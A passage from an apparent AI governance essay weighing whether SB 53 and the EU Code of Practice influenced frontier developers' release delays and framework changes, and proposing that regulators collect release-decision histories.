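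The law could still have contributed, because SB 53 and the EU Code both give a developer reasons to follow its own framework. To separate the law's influence from OpenAI's other motives, a researcher would need to know whether the failed standard was in the legally required framework before the tests, who wanted to release the model anyway, and what the company's lawyers advised. The public accounts don't include this information or show how much the delay reduced risk. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, but outsiders can't tell how far OpenAI had fixed the problems and how far the model simply performed better in the tests.

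Other examples are also hard to attribute to regulation. The developers that added biological safeguards in 2025 after inconclusive tests had adopted their frameworks voluntarily, before California's law existed. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos 5.1 to vetted users under a policy that was also voluntary at first.

There is some evidence that legal duties don't stop companies from lowering their standards. In December 2025, a month before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework separate from its voluntary policy. Stelling and colleagues graded the older voluntary policy because it was more comprehensive. In February 2026, Anthropic removed the promise to pause unilaterally from the voluntary policy, and having a legally required framework did not prevent this. Anthropic explained its reasons at length, which is more than Google DeepMind or xAI had done.

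Researchers will struggle to repeat Bennear's method for frontier AI. Bennear could compare thousands of plants in states with and without planning laws, but frontier AI has only a few leading developers, and the same laws cover nearly all of them. Catastrophes are also too rare to count. Detailed histories of individual decisions are more promising, and regulators are best placed to collect them. The AI Office could ask each developer for its planned and actual release dates, the test results it had at each point, and the reasons for any change. If it published anonymised summaries, outsiders could at least see whether developers ever delay a model because of a duty in the Code, and how often they change the framework instead.
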